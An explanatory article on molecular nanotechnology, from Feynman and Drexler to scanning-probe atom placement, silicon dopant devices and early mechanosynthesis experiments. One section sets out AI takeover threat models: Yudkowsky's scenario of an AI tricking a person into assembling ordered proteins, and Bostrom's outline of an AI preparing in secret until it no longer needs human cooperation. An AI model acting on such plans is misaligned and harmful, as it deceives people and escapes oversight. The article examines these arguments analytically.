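# Molecular nanotechnology and the physical limits of what a superintelligence could build

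## Atom-by-atom manufacturing and the argument built on it

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed technology for building complex objects with molecule-sized machines that control where each atom goes. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea between 1981 and 1992. He used the term "molecular manufacturing" for making goods in useful quantities with such machines, though many writers now prefer "atomically precise manufacturing". No general machine of this kind exists, but living cells contain molecular machines with narrower abilities, and physicists have been moving single atoms around on surfaces since about 1990. This mixed evidence is partly why the idea has been hard to either accept or dismiss.

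Molecular nanotechnology also features in an argument about artificial intelligence. A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including science and engineering. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Nick Bostrom, who have all written about the dangers of such a system, have each described it inventing molecular nanotechnology and gaining physical power that no human institution could match. Whether that could happen depends on whether physical law allows the machines, whether anyone knows how to make them, and how fast they could be made. These questions are easy to confuse, but a device can be physically possible long before anyone is able to design it, as the transistor was in 1850.

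### Atoms, bonds and quantities

The natural unit of length here is the nanometre, a billionth of a metre. A human hair is about 80,000 nanometres thick. In diamond, each carbon atom sits about 0.15 nanometres from its nearest neighbours, so a one-nanometre cube of diamond contains roughly 176 atoms.

Two atoms form a covalent bond when they share electrons. The bond's strength is the energy needed to break it, usually measured in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and breaking a strong covalent bond takes a few of them. Diamond is hard because every atom in it has four such bonds, in a rigid lattice that runs through the whole crystal. Drexler calls stiff solids with a diamond-like network of bonds "diamondoid". Proteins, the chain molecules that do most of the mechanical and chemical work in cells, are softer. Covalent bonds run along the chain, but much weaker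 attractions fold it into its working shape and hold it there.

Another property of covalent bonds that matters to a manufacturer is that each one either forms or does not, whereas a machinist's cut is always slightly off and the errors add up from part to part. In Semiconductor Digest's *Making sense of the molecular machine shop*, Chris Phoenix, a co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, concluded that a builder accurate enough to make each bond in the right place turns out exactly the product in the design, with no gradual loss of precision. Errors are still possible, but they are wrong or missing bonds instead of slightly wrong dimensions.

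The number of atoms is also a problem. One gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² of them. A machine that placed one atom every second would need about 1.6 quadrillion years to build a gram of diamond, more than 100,000 times the age of the universe. At a million atoms a second, it would still need 1.6 billion years. Anyone who proposes to make ordinary objects this way therefore needs an enormous number of machines working in parallel, and has to explain where they would come from. The usual answer is that machines would build more machines.

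### From Feynman's lecture to *Nanosystems*

Histories of molecular nanotechnology usually begin with an after-dinner talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In the printed version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) asked how far people could shrink writing, computers and machines before the laws of physics stopped them. He calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, all the books in the world would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He said that he was describing what the known laws allow and leaving aside how anyone would do it, and he contrasted his subject with anti-gravity, which would need different laws.

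He did sketch a method for machines. Workers in nuclear plants already handled radioactive material with remote "slave" hands that copied an operator's movements. Feynman proposed building a set of such hands at one-quarter scale, using them to make quarter-size tools, then using those tools to make hands at one-sixteenth scale, and so on. Six rounds reach roughly 1/4000 of the original size. If each set of hands makes ten sets at the next scale, six rounds also yield a million sets. The material costs almost nothing, because a billion lathes at 1/4000 scale contain less than 2 per cent of the metal in one full-size lathe.

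Feynman also saw difficulties in it. Each linkage passes its looseness on to the smaller one it drives, until the last in the series shakes too badly to be useful. The builders would therefore have to restore the precision of their tools at every stage before going on. He called it "a very long and very difficult program." Very small parts would also stick together, because the weak attractions between molecules matter more as weight matters less, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would not fall off.

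Feynman turned to atoms only near the end of his talk. He asked what would happen if people could arrange them one by one, "within reason", since some arrangements are chemically unstable. A physicist might then make any substance a chemist wrote down by putting the atoms where the chemist said. Feynman found nothing in the principles of physics against it, though he added, half joking, that by the time his devices worked, chemists would have learned to make anything by their own methods. He also noted that if a machine is only 100 atoms high, its maker need only get the height right to within half of one per cent to make every copy exactly the same height.

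The extent of this lecture's influence is doubtful. Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative* points out that Feynman never used the word "nanotechnology" and that the scientific literature hardly mentioned the talk until the 1980s, when people who had arrived at similar ideas looked for a founder.

Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, started with molecules that already do mechanical work, rather than with large hands that make smaller ones, as Feynman had proposed. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order encoded by a strand of RNA. Drexler reasoned that if chemists learned to design new proteins, they could design some to serve as machine parts. Machines made from those parts could hold reactive groups of atoms in position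 with atomic precision and build things other than proteins. Engineers could then avoid the obstacles that conventional microtechnology faces as its features shrink.

The plan depended on designing proteins, which is a different problem from predicting the shapes of natural ones. An engineer can choose, from a vast number of possible sequences, one that folds reliably into the desired shape, while a biologist has to explain whatever sequence evolution produced. Drexler reported in a note he added to the paper in 1988 that design had made substantial progress compared with prediction.

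Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Its first chapter, *Engines of Construction*, opens with examples of things that differ in how their atoms are arranged, such as coal and diamond, or cancer and healthy tissue. The book's central device is the molecular assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, describes it as something like an industrial robot that holds reactive pieces of molecule and so controls where and when each chemical reaction takes place. This kind of chemistry, which makes or breaks chosen bonds by mechanically positioning the parts that react, is called mechanosynthesis.

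In two passages of the book that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler explains why he expected assemblers to be both fast and numerous. If the tips of two arms move equally fast, the shorter arm finishes its stroke sooner, in proportion to its length. An assembler's arm would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so it could move back and forth about fifty million times as often, and a million strokes a second would be slow for it. Assemblers would become numerous by being copied, but an assembler can't copy itself alone. It also needs raw materials and energy, other machinery to process them, a molecular tape that carries the instructions, and a reader that turns those instructions into movements of the arm. The assembler, the other machinery, the tape and the reader together make up a replicator, provided the tape describes how to build all of them, including itself.

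*Engines of Creation* uses the term "universal assemblers" in a section heading and says they could build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist. It also says they would not be able to build everything that could exist. Drexler complained for years afterwards that critics had attacked a claim of total universality that he never made.

His technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992), is narrower and more careful, and it drops the free-standing replicator. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, the anniversary edition of the earlier book, explained that further study had shown tiny self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient. He instead described factories of desktop size or larger, in which fixed rows of molecular devices would bond small molecules into blocks and bigger devices would join the blocks into products. Such a factory could make the parts of another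 factory, so capacity could still double, but no machine would need to move around and gather its own materials.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked into the subject around 2015 and copied out the main figures that *Nanosystems* puts forward. The table gives some of them, each with a plain equivalent.

| Capability that *Nanosystems* proposes | Rough equivalent |
|---|---|
| Positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres | Two-thirds of the length of a carbon–carbon bond |
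| More than 10⁶ bonding operations per device per second | One every microsecond or faster |
| A 1-kilogram object in under 10⁴ seconds | Less than three hours |
| A production system that doubles its capital stock in under 10⁴ seconds | At least eight doublings a day |
| Components with a tensile strength above 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals | 25 times that of a very strong steel |

The figures are consistent with each other. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms. If each device performs a million operations per second and places one atom per operation, it takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ devices to place them all in 10⁴ seconds.

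In *Nanosystems*, Drexler chose designs that were easy to analyse. He used diamondoid parts because they are stiff, and an engineer can calculate how a stiff part behaves more reliably than how a floppy one does. His computers use sliding rods for the same reason, since in 1992 rods were easier to analyse than electronics on that scale. But nobody can make the objects that are easiest to analyse. Drexler described this trade-off in Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). He said that "soft" nanotechnology, which uses self-assembling biological molecules in water, is hard to design but fairly simple to make, while "hard" nanotechnology is simple to design but its fabrication "is not yet possible."

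In the route Drexler proposed to Open Philanthropy, self-assembling biological molecules would first form a crude "3D printer" that works in solution and guides the bonding of ready-made building blocks. It would be accurate to about a nanometre, which is too coarse to position small molecules. These printers would build stiffer and more capable ones, and after enough generations production would move out of water into dry factories that handle hard materials. Drexler had not written much about that last step. A dry factory would need machinery to bring molecules to the work site and orient them, whereas in water random thermal motion delivers them and turns them until they fit.

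### What "nanotechnology" came to mean

The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very fine machining, but *Engines of Creation* made it famous, and its meaning changed as a result. According to Drexler, researchers who already worked on small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors found that calling their work nanotechnology greatly increased interest in it. In 2001 the United States launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative, a multi-billion-dollar programme. Drexler says its founders deliberately excluded molecular manufacturing, partly because popular stories about swarms of self-copying "nanobots" had made the subject embarrassing. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued against Drexler's chemistry in print in 2003.

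That account comes from an aggrieved party, but outsiders agree on its outline. Umbrello and Baum (2018), in *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*, say that the prospect of atomically precise manufacturing was central to establishing nanotechnology as a field, and that the field later played it down in favour of more modest and achievable work. As a result, "nanotechnology" now has a broad meaning as well as Drexler's original one. Carbon nanotubes, sunscreen particles and the latest computer chips are all nanotechnology in the broad sense. None of them is molecular manufacturing, because nobody can feed a design file into the process and get back an arbitrary large object with its atoms in specified places. The billions that governments and firms have spent on nanotechnology are therefore weak evidence for or against Drexler's proposal.

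Congress eventually asked for an assessment, and a committee of the US National Academies delivered one in 2006. According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the committee identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations. But it declined to use them to predict what future factories could do, because the attainable error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time." Drexler welcomed the report as the first competent review of his work.

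### How a superintelligence enters the story

Drexler had human engineers in mind for most of this work. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked what would happen if the engineer were a machine that thought far better and faster. In "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a 2008 book chapter, he sketched how an AI with only an internet connection might acquire physical tools. The AI works out how to design proteins for chosen functions, orders them from commercial laboratories and gets an unwitting person to combine them. The proteins assemble themselves into a crude builder that can take instructions from outside. This builder makes a better one, and the process repeats until it produces molecular nanotechnology. These steps broadly follow Drexler's soft-to-hard path, but take days instead of decades.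 Yudkowsky imagined the AI reaching molecular nanotechnology about a week after it could solve the protein folding problem, which is to work out the shape that a given protein chain will fold into.

Yudkowsky returned to the scenario in 2022 in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". The last machines in the series are now what he calls diamondoid bacteria, which are microscopic, made from hard covalent solids, and able to copy themselves using solar power. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage and notes that he offers it as a "lower bound". He means that a superintelligence could do at least this well, since a human thought of the plan, and would probably find something better. On his view, a flaw in this plan therefore does little to make anyone safe.

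Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the scenario to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He lists six "superpowers", or kinds of task at which an AI might come to excel. One is technology research, and his examples of it include nanotechnology. He retells Yudkowsky's protein scenario to illustrate how such a system might act. In Bostrom's own outline of a takeover, an AI first prepares in secret and acts openly only once it no longer needs human cooperation. An AI that can only send messages needs people to carry out its plans, and nanotechnology is one way it could gain its own means of production and stop depending on them.

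Yudkowsky and Soares give the fullest recent statement of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. One page of the supplement, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, starts from biology. They argue that solar-powered, self-copying, microscopic factories are possible because algae already are such factories, and many strains double in less than a day. The ribosome is a general-purpose protein factory, since the same machine makes the proteins of a porcupine and of a bacterium.

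They then argue that biology shows only the minimum of what is possible, and that the upper limit is far higher. Natural selection works by small accidental changes, each of which must be useful immediately, so it cannot reach designs that become useful only when complete, such as an arm that positions single atoms. They add that proteins suit evolution because the forces that fold them are weak, which lets a random mutation produce a slightly different and occasionally better shape. The same weakness, in their view, makes proteins a poor structural material for an engineer who can plan ahead. Their estimate of what is possible beyond biology, which includes factories that double in number every hour, comes from *Nanosystems*.

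The argument also relies on the ribosome to explain how a designer could reach atom-by-atom manufacturing. Ribosomes make only proteins, but proteins help build other materials, such as bone and wood. A designer who understood proteins well enough could therefore use ribosomes to make protein tools, then use those to make smaller, more precise tools that work in stronger materials.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that a technology can be achievable in principle without being within reach of the first AI systems smarter than humans. Their best guess is that atomically precise manufacturing would be within reach, because the remaining work "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge", meaning that thinking can solve it, and because they do not expect the stage of experiments and tests to be very long. They also say that their wider case does not depend on this guess, and the takeover story in the book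 does not use general atomically precise manufacturing.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of the supplement, concedes part of the point about experiments in advance. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip, two hours of which are spent riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times faster than the horse shortens the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times faster, because choosing the groceries still takes an hour. Thinking faster likewise doesn't speed up the slow physical steps of research. The page answers that a better mind also learns more from each experiment, chooses more informative ones and runs more of them in parallel.

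### The premises, and what would bear on them

The argument rests on five premises. Its defenders seldom list them, and in much of the dispute over nanotechnology and AI, one side defends one premise while the other attacks a different one.

1. *Physics permits general molecular manufacturing.* "General" means a wide range of stable and useful structures, since neither Feynman nor Drexler claimed that every arrangement of atoms could be built. This is purely a matter of physical possibility. Calculations of forces, reaction energies and thermal motion bear on it, and so do laboratory cases in which someone has made a chosen bond by mechanical positioning. Living cells show that molecular machines can build complex things from soft materials in water, and whether the lesson carries over to hard materials in a dry factory is something the calculations and experiments have to settle. A single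 design that fails tells little, because the premise needs only some design to work.

2. *A path leads there from present tools.* Here the subject is engineering knowledge. A finished factory could be perfectly lawful and still out of reach if no chain of buildable machines ended in it, each good enough to make the next. Feynman's shaking linkages are the classic example of how such a chain can fail. The relevant evidence consists of working intermediate stages: molecular devices that someone has built and used to build something more capable than themselves. Calculations about the finished factory hardly touch the question.

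3. *A superintelligence could find the path mostly by thought.* This is also a claim about engineering knowledge, but about how a mind acquires it. If existing data and known physical laws are enough to predict what a new molecular device will do, a sufficiently good reasoner can design the whole series of machines at its desk. If they are not, it has to build things and see. The most telling evidence is the record of computational design in chemistry and biology, in particular how often a design works at the first attempt and how many rounds of trial the others need.

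4. *The path is short in calendar time.* This one concerns speed, and it can fail even if the previous premise is true. Suppose a superintelligence had a flawless plan with 100 steps, each of which depended on the product of the one before and took a week to carry out. The plan would take nearly two years. What counts as evidence is how long it takes to synthesise a molecule, ship it, grow a culture or measure a result, and how many of those operations have to happen one after another instead of in parallel.

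5. *The result scales quickly.* A single working assembler is a laboratory curiosity. To get from one device to the 5 × 10¹⁵ that would make a kilogram of product in under three hours takes about 52 doublings. At an hour per doubling that is a little over two days, and at a month per doubling it is more than four years. The rate depends on how fast each device works, how often it errs, how much energy and raw material reach it and how fast the heat can get out. Physical law sets ceilings on several of these quantities, and engineering decides how close a real system comes to them.

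Only premises 3 and 4 concern artificial intelligence. The other three would raise the same questions if every engineer were human, and Drexler defended them with human engineers in mind while leaving the date open. *Unbounding the Future*, a popular book he wrote with two co-authors in 1991, says in the chapter *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* that the trend towards control of atoms is clear but the precise path and timetable are unpredictable. Yudkowsky added the argument that a fast enough mind would make the timetable short whatever the path.

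The conclusion that a new superintelligence could soon build almost anything needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. But the premises are not independent. If stiff molecular parts behave as simply as Drexler's calculations assume, that makes a design easier to get right by thought alone, reduces the number of trials, and helps the finished machines run fast with few errors. If small molecular systems keep surprising the people who build them, several premises become less likely together.

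## Moving single atoms with a scanning probe

Three years after Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM in California, used the tip of a microscope to move a single atom to a place he had chosen. Physicists have since moved thousands of atoms with such tips, and a few groups have used the technique to build working electronic devices. All of them have had to work around the fact that weakly bound atoms are easy to push across a surface but drift away when it warms up, while strongly bound atoms stay put but are hard to move. The main methods differ mostly in how they handle this trade-off.

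### How the microscopes work

Gerd Binnig and Heinrich Rohrer built the first scanning tunnelling microscope (STM) at IBM's Zurich laboratory in 1981. An STM sweeps a sharp metal needle, the tip, back and forth a few atomic diameters above a surface that conducts electricity, with a small voltage between the two. In everyday physics no current would flow, because the electrons lack the energy to cross the gap. Quantum mechanics gives each electron a small chance of turning up on the other side anyway, an effect called tunnelling. To a good approximation, the current I follows the formula

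I ∝ V · e^(−2κd), where κ = √(2mφ) / ħ

Here V is the voltage, d is the width of the gap, m is the mass of the electron, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, and φ is the energy it takes to pull an electron out of the metal. For most metals φ is 4 to 5 electronvolts, so the current falls by a factor of eight to ten for every extra ångström (a tenth of a nanometre) of distance. Lutz and Gross (2020), in *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms*, express the same rule as a hundredfold rise in current when the tip moves one atomic diameter closer.

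This steepness makes single atoms visible. If one atom at the end of the tip sticks out an ångström further than its neighbours, it carries about ten times as much current as any of them, so even a fairly blunt needle can behave as if it ended in a single atom. A feedback circuit raises or lowers the tip to hold the current at a set value, and the tip's height, recorded line by line, forms an image of the surface. Eigler's STM ran in a very high vacuum at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero, and its tip shook by only 2 picometres, about a hundredth of an atom's diameter. By the formula, that much shaking changes the current by less than 5 per cent.

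The atomic force microscope (AFM), which researchers at IBM and Stanford introduced in 1986, measures the force between tip and surface instead of a current, so it also works on insulators. In many modern versions, the tip sits on a small vibrating prong. The surface pulls or pushes on the tip, which shifts the vibration frequency, and the experimenter calculates the force from that shift. Many low-temperature instruments now record current and force together.

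In 2008, Markus Ternes and colleagues used this kind of measurement to find out how hard a tip has to pull on an atom to move it. Moving a cobalt atom took a sideways force of about 210 piconewtons (trillionths of a newton) on platinum, but only about 17 on copper. Because the force depends heavily on the surface, an experimenter who has learned to move an atom on one surface has to learn again on another.

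### Dragging, lifting and dropping

Xenon was a good element to begin with because it hardly bonds to anything, so only a weak attraction holds a xenon atom to a nickel surface. To move one, Eigler lowered the tip until it attracted the atom strongly enough to pull it along, moved the tip sideways, and then raised it to leave the atom behind. He and Erhard Schweizer published the result in 1990. According to Lutz and Gross, the two men spent 22 hours at the keyboard of a personal computer arranging 35 xenon atoms into the letters "IBM", each 5 nanometres tall. They averaged nearly 38 minutes per atom.

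A tip can also lift an atom off the surface and put it back. Eigler, Lutz and Rudge (1991), in *An atomic switch realized with the scanning tunnelling microscope*, moved one xenon atom back and forth between a nickel surface and the tip. A voltage pulse moved the atom to the tip, a pulse of the opposite polarity moved it back, and the electrical conductance of the gap showed where it was. IBM researchers later used the same basic method with iron, picking up each atom with one voltage pulse and setting it down on a thin insulating film with another. Twelve atoms placed this way made a magnet that could store one bit.

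Lifting and dropping atoms is much closer than towing them to what a molecular assembler would have to do, since an object with any height needs atoms on top of other atoms. It is also much less reliable. In *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*, a review of two decades of force microscopy at the University of Nottingham, Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) report an attempt to build small copper clusters by dropping atoms from the tip. They loaded the tip by driving it 5 nanometres into a copper crystal, then lowered it towards the surface at chosen spots, aiming to deposit one atom each time. They once deposited five single atoms in a row, but describe that as the exception. More often the tip released one atom and then a clump. Other groups have done better, consistently transferring single atoms over hundreds of events.

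The Nottingham group next dropped copper atoms beside ones already on the surface. Aiming directly at the top of an atom only knocked it sideways, so they had to aim slightly off centre. This let them make a compact triangle of three atoms. Sliding cannot make that shape, because a third atom that slides up to a pair always joins the end of the line. They also have what they call tentative evidence of a four-atom cluster that is not flat. So as of September 2026, building a second layer of atoms with this method was still work in progress for this group.

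### Swapped atoms and missing atoms

Letters made of xenon atoms survive only in extreme cold. Patterns that last at higher temperatures require atoms that bind more strongly to the surface, and moving those atoms takes more than a gentle pull from the probe.

Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues found one solution in 2008, using an AFM at room temperature on a surface of silicon covered by a single layer of tin atoms. When they brought the tip close enough to a tin atom, that atom swapped places with a silicon atom at the end of the tip. By repeating the swap, they wrote patterns of silicon into the tin. The atoms stayed in place because each one sat in a proper site in the layer instead of resting loosely on top. Alonso Perez and colleagues admire the method, particularly because the tip keeps returning to a usable state, but they call the combination of tin and silicon "bespoke". The energies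 happen to favour the swap in this case, and the method doesn't readily transfer to other materials.

Kalff, Rebergen and colleagues (2016), in *A kilobyte rewritable atomic memory*, stored data by moving gaps in a layer of atoms. They covered a copper crystal with a square grid of chlorine atoms in which about one site in nine was empty. A chlorine atom next to an empty site can hop into it, which moves the gap one step the other way, as in a sliding-tile puzzle. The team triggered each hop with a current of roughly a microampere from an STM tip. A chlorine atom and an adjacent gap in the same column stored one bit, and their order determined whether it was 0 or 1.

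The full memory held 8,128 bits, and the team wrote a passage from Feynman's 1959 lecture into it. A computer did nearly all the work. It scanned an area, located the gaps, planned a route for each one, steered the tip, and checked after every move that the gap was in the right place. Building a block of 64 bits took about 10 minutes. At that rate, the 127 working blocks would take about 21 hours, slightly less than Eigler and Schweizer spent on 35 xenon atoms.

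Each gap could only be at a site on the chlorine grid, never between sites, so the computer could detect and correct errors. But the team couldn't create or remove gaps without damaging the tip, so the number of gaps was fixed when they prepared the surface. Flaws and contamination made 17 of the 144 blocks unusable, and the program skipped them.

Kalff and colleagues built the memory at 1.5 kelvin, and a test pattern at 77.5 kelvin was still intact after 44 hours. That is a large improvement on loose atoms on metal surfaces, which heat dislodges above about 10 kelvin. But the energy barrier to a chlorine atom hopping is only about 0.3 electronvolts. At room temperature, the formula the team used to estimate the hopping rate gives hundreds of millions of hops a second.

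### Placing phosphorus in silicon

Silicon is at the other end of the trade-off. Its covalent bonds hold atoms firmly at room temperature, so a tip usually can't adjust an atom's position after it has landed, and the atom has to land in the right place the first time. Since the early 1990s physicists have managed this with hydrogen lithography, which uses a kind of stencil and is the most developed form of atomic-scale manufacturing. *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025), written by many of the groups that practise the method, describes it in detail.

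The process begins with a clean, flat silicon crystal whose surface atoms each carry one hydrogen atom. The hydrogen occupies bonds that would otherwise react with anything nearby. Electrons from an STM tip then knock off hydrogen atoms at chosen places. Each removal leaves an unsatisfied, reactive bond called a dangling bond. At higher voltages the electrons eject the hydrogen directly. At lower voltages, which give finer control, a stream of electrons shakes the silicon–hydrogen bond until it breaks.

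Next the operator lets in phosphine, a gas whose molecules have one phosphorus and three hydrogen atoms. Phosphine sticks only where the hydrogen is missing. Gentle heating makes the phosphorus atom take the place of a silicon atom in the crystal. Finally the operator grows more silicon on top, at around one atomic layer a minute so that the heat does not shift the phosphorus, and adds electrical contacts in an ordinary clean room. In the standard process the tip only opens a hole of the right size in the hydrogen, and chemical reactions put the phosphorus in place without the tip touching it.

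The chemistry also causes most of the trouble. At a site meant for one atom, a phosphorus atom enters the crystal only about 63 per cent of the time, because the pieces of a phosphine molecule can rejoin and leave the surface. Arsine, the equivalent gas with arsenic, breaks apart faster and does not escape in this way. It succeeds about 97 per cent of the time with a hole four silicon atoms in size, and researchers used it to make the first flawless two-by-two array of single dopant atoms (foreign atoms that change how a semiconductor conducts) in silicon. All four sites would come out right nearly nine times in ten at arsine's success rate, compared with about one time in six at phosphine's. Researchers have also used the tip to force single phosphorus atoms into place, but this takes so long, and needs such a stable tip, that it is practical only at low temperatures and for a few sites.

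These techniques have produced devices. Physicists first placed a single phosphorus atom in silicon, to within about a nanometre, in 2003. A single-atom transistor followed in 2012 and an integrated circuit in 2022. In *An 11-qubit atom processor in silicon* (2025), Edlbauer, Wang and colleagues describe a small quantum computer from their employer, the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit. Nine of the eleven qubits are the nuclei of phosphorus atoms, in one group of four and another of five, and the other two are electrons, one for each group. The team placed the groups 13 nanometres apart so that the two electrons would interact. The device runs at about 16 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. The company reports that its basic operations are correct 99.5 to 99.99 per cent of the time, which is very good for a silicon quantum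 computer.

Engineers still can't quite put nine atoms exactly where they want them. The team controlled the distance between the groups and the number of atoms in each, but not the exact site of every atom within a group. They say precise placement could improve the device in future. For now, they measure what they have made. The first calibration covers 96 separate resonance frequencies, which differ because each arrangement of the nuclear spins affects the electrons a little differently. Two of the roadmap's contributors, Joris Keizer and Michelle Simmons, who work on the same technology, write that control of both the number of atoms and the exact site of each one is "just out of reach".

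Robert Wolkow, Lucian Livadaru and Jason Pitters, who also contributed to the roadmap, sound more confident. They leave out the phosphorus and use the dangling bonds themselves as the working parts of a circuit. They report error-free patterns of more than 100 dangling bonds, and an operator can correct mistakes by putting a hydrogen atom back. On this basis they say that the old goal of atomically precise manufacturing "is at hand". That is a fair claim for patterns of missing hydrogen on silicon, but it rests on one operation, removing or restoring a hydrogen atom, on one kind of surface. The finished pattern also has to stay in a vacuum because the exposed bonds react with air. They estimate that fabrication would have to become 100,000 times faster before complex devices were feasible, although they say that about a thousandfold improvement has already been shown.

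### Faster tools, and printers that sell the word "atomic"

Lithography with a single tip is slow. Joseph Lyding, who led the first hydrogen lithography experiments, estimates in the roadmap that a tip writes about a hundred billion times more slowly than the light-based machines that print commercial chips. Faster ways of getting chosen atoms into silicon are less precise. Ion implantation fires charged atoms into the crystal one at a time. At 10,000 atoms an hour, implanting a million would take 100 hours. The beam reliably hits only within 100 nanometres of its target, or hundreds of silicon atoms. Extreme ultraviolet light, which chipmakers already use, can strip hydrogen from silicon over wide areas, but it can't pick out single atoms, and no one had made a quantum device with it by the time of the roadmap.

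Some companies now sell "atomic-scale" manufacturing, using the term in a different sense from moving single atoms. The trade site 3DPrint.com reported in *ATLANT 3D Scales Atomic-Level Additive Manufacturing for Chips and AI* (2026) on a new ATLANT 3D machine that deposits extremely thin amounts of material only where a user wants them. The company calls the process Direct Atomic Layer Processing. The name recalls atomic layer deposition, an older technique that works in rounds. In each round, a gas reacts with a surface, and the reaction stops once the gas has used up all the reactive sites. A second gas then reacts with the new layer and makes fresh sites for the next round. Each round adds at most about one layer of atoms, so the operator sets the thickness by counting rounds.

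"Atomic" therefore describes how thin the layer is. The user decides where the patch goes, but inside the patch the atoms attach wherever the chemistry allows. A patch one atom thick and only a thousandth of a millimetre across contains about ten million of them. The machine is not evidence that anybody can build an object by choosing where each atom goes. Laboratories want it for making and testing small samples quickly, and ATLANT 3D says that it handles more than 450 types of material, far more than anyone has placed with a scanning probe.

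### What the methods have in common

All the scanning-probe methods start from an atomically flat surface, because the tip comes from above and the operator needs a regular background to recognise the target. Even the three-dimensional silicon devices are stacks of flat layers. The operator buries one layer, tries to grow an equally smooth surface on top, and starts again. The placed atoms are also a tiny minority of the atoms in a device. In the 11-qubit processor, nine phosphorus atoms matter individually, and they sit inside a silicon crystal formed by ordinary crystal growth.

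The range of elements is also narrow. The cases above cover xenon, iron, copper, chlorine, tin, silicon, hydrogen, phosphorus and arsenic, and each needed its own surface and procedure. All of the work takes place in a vacuum, since a stray molecule can ruin a reactive site. Silicon devices need a pressure of around a few times 10⁻¹¹ torr. Most of the work is also done at low temperatures, although Sugimoto's swaps and the patterns in hydrogen on silicon show that this isn't necessary if the bonds are strong enough.

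The tip is probably the worst of the shared problems in turning these methods into a general manufacturing technology. Experimenters rarely know how the atoms at its point are arranged, though diagrams show a neat pyramid ending in a single atom. Alonso Perez and colleagues photographed one of their tips with an electron microscope after long use. It looked badly mangled but had been moving caesium atoms with atomic precision, because one atom happened to stick out furthest. When a tip stops working, experimenters usually push it into the surface and hope that its atoms end up in a better arrangement. The roadmap calls tip preparation "an area of artform". The shape of the tip also affected the current that Kalff and colleagues needed to move a gap, which varied by half in either direction.

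An unknown tip can also produce misleading images. In 2013 and 2014, AFM images of neighbouring molecules showed sharp lines where chemists expected hydrogen bonds, which are weak links between molecules, and some researchers thought the lines were images of the bonds. Similar lines then appeared between atoms that had no bond. The flexible molecule at the end of the tip had produced the lines by bending as it passed over the gap.

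Almost any tip can tow a xenon atom, because almost any tip will attract one. But when the tip has to take part in a chemical reaction, the outcome depends much more on which atoms are at its end and which way their bonds point. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. They place molecules of known structure on the surface, where the molecules both image the probe and react with it.

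## Making and breaking chosen bonds by mechanical force

Barrera and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, wanted a probe of known structure to use for mechanosynthesis. For about forty years after Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, people mostly calculated how it would work or argued that it couldn't. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the company reported the outcomes of more than 700 attempts.

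### How a push replaces heat

Many reactions that release energy overall still don't start on their own. The atoms must first pass through a stage in which old bonds have stretched and new ones have only half formed, and reaching that stage takes energy. Chemists call this energy the activation barrier. In a flask, molecules get over it by colliding hard enough, and heating makes hard collisions more common.

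Barrera and colleagues calculated the energy barrier that a hydrogen atom must cross to move from a silicon surface to a carbon atom at the end of a molecule. The carbon atom is very reactive because it has an unpaired electron, and it binds hydrogen about 2 eV more strongly than silicon does. The height of the barrier depends on how far apart the silicon and the carbon are. At one separation it is about 1.2 eV. When the two sides come a tenth of a nanometre closer, the barrier disappears and the hydrogen's energy falls all the way from silicon to carbon, so the hydrogen moves across. It stays on the carbon when the experimenter pulls the two sides apart again, because the carbon binds it more strongly.

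The usual estimate for how often an atom crosses a barrier shows how much difference that tenth of a nanometre makes:

rate ≈ ν · e^(−E/kT)

E is the height of the barrier, T is the temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature to energy), and ν is how often the atom vibrates against the barrier, roughly ten trillion times a second. With a barrier of 1.2 eV, a hydrogen atom at room temperature would cross about once in five or six months. At 4.4 kelvin, the temperature of the CBN experiment, it would not cross in the lifetime of the universe. With no barrier, it crosses almost at once at either temperature. In practice, hydrogen is light enough to tunnel through the barrier shortly before it disappears completely. The motor that moves the probe supplies the energy that heat would supply in a flask, and the reaction doesn't need an electric current.

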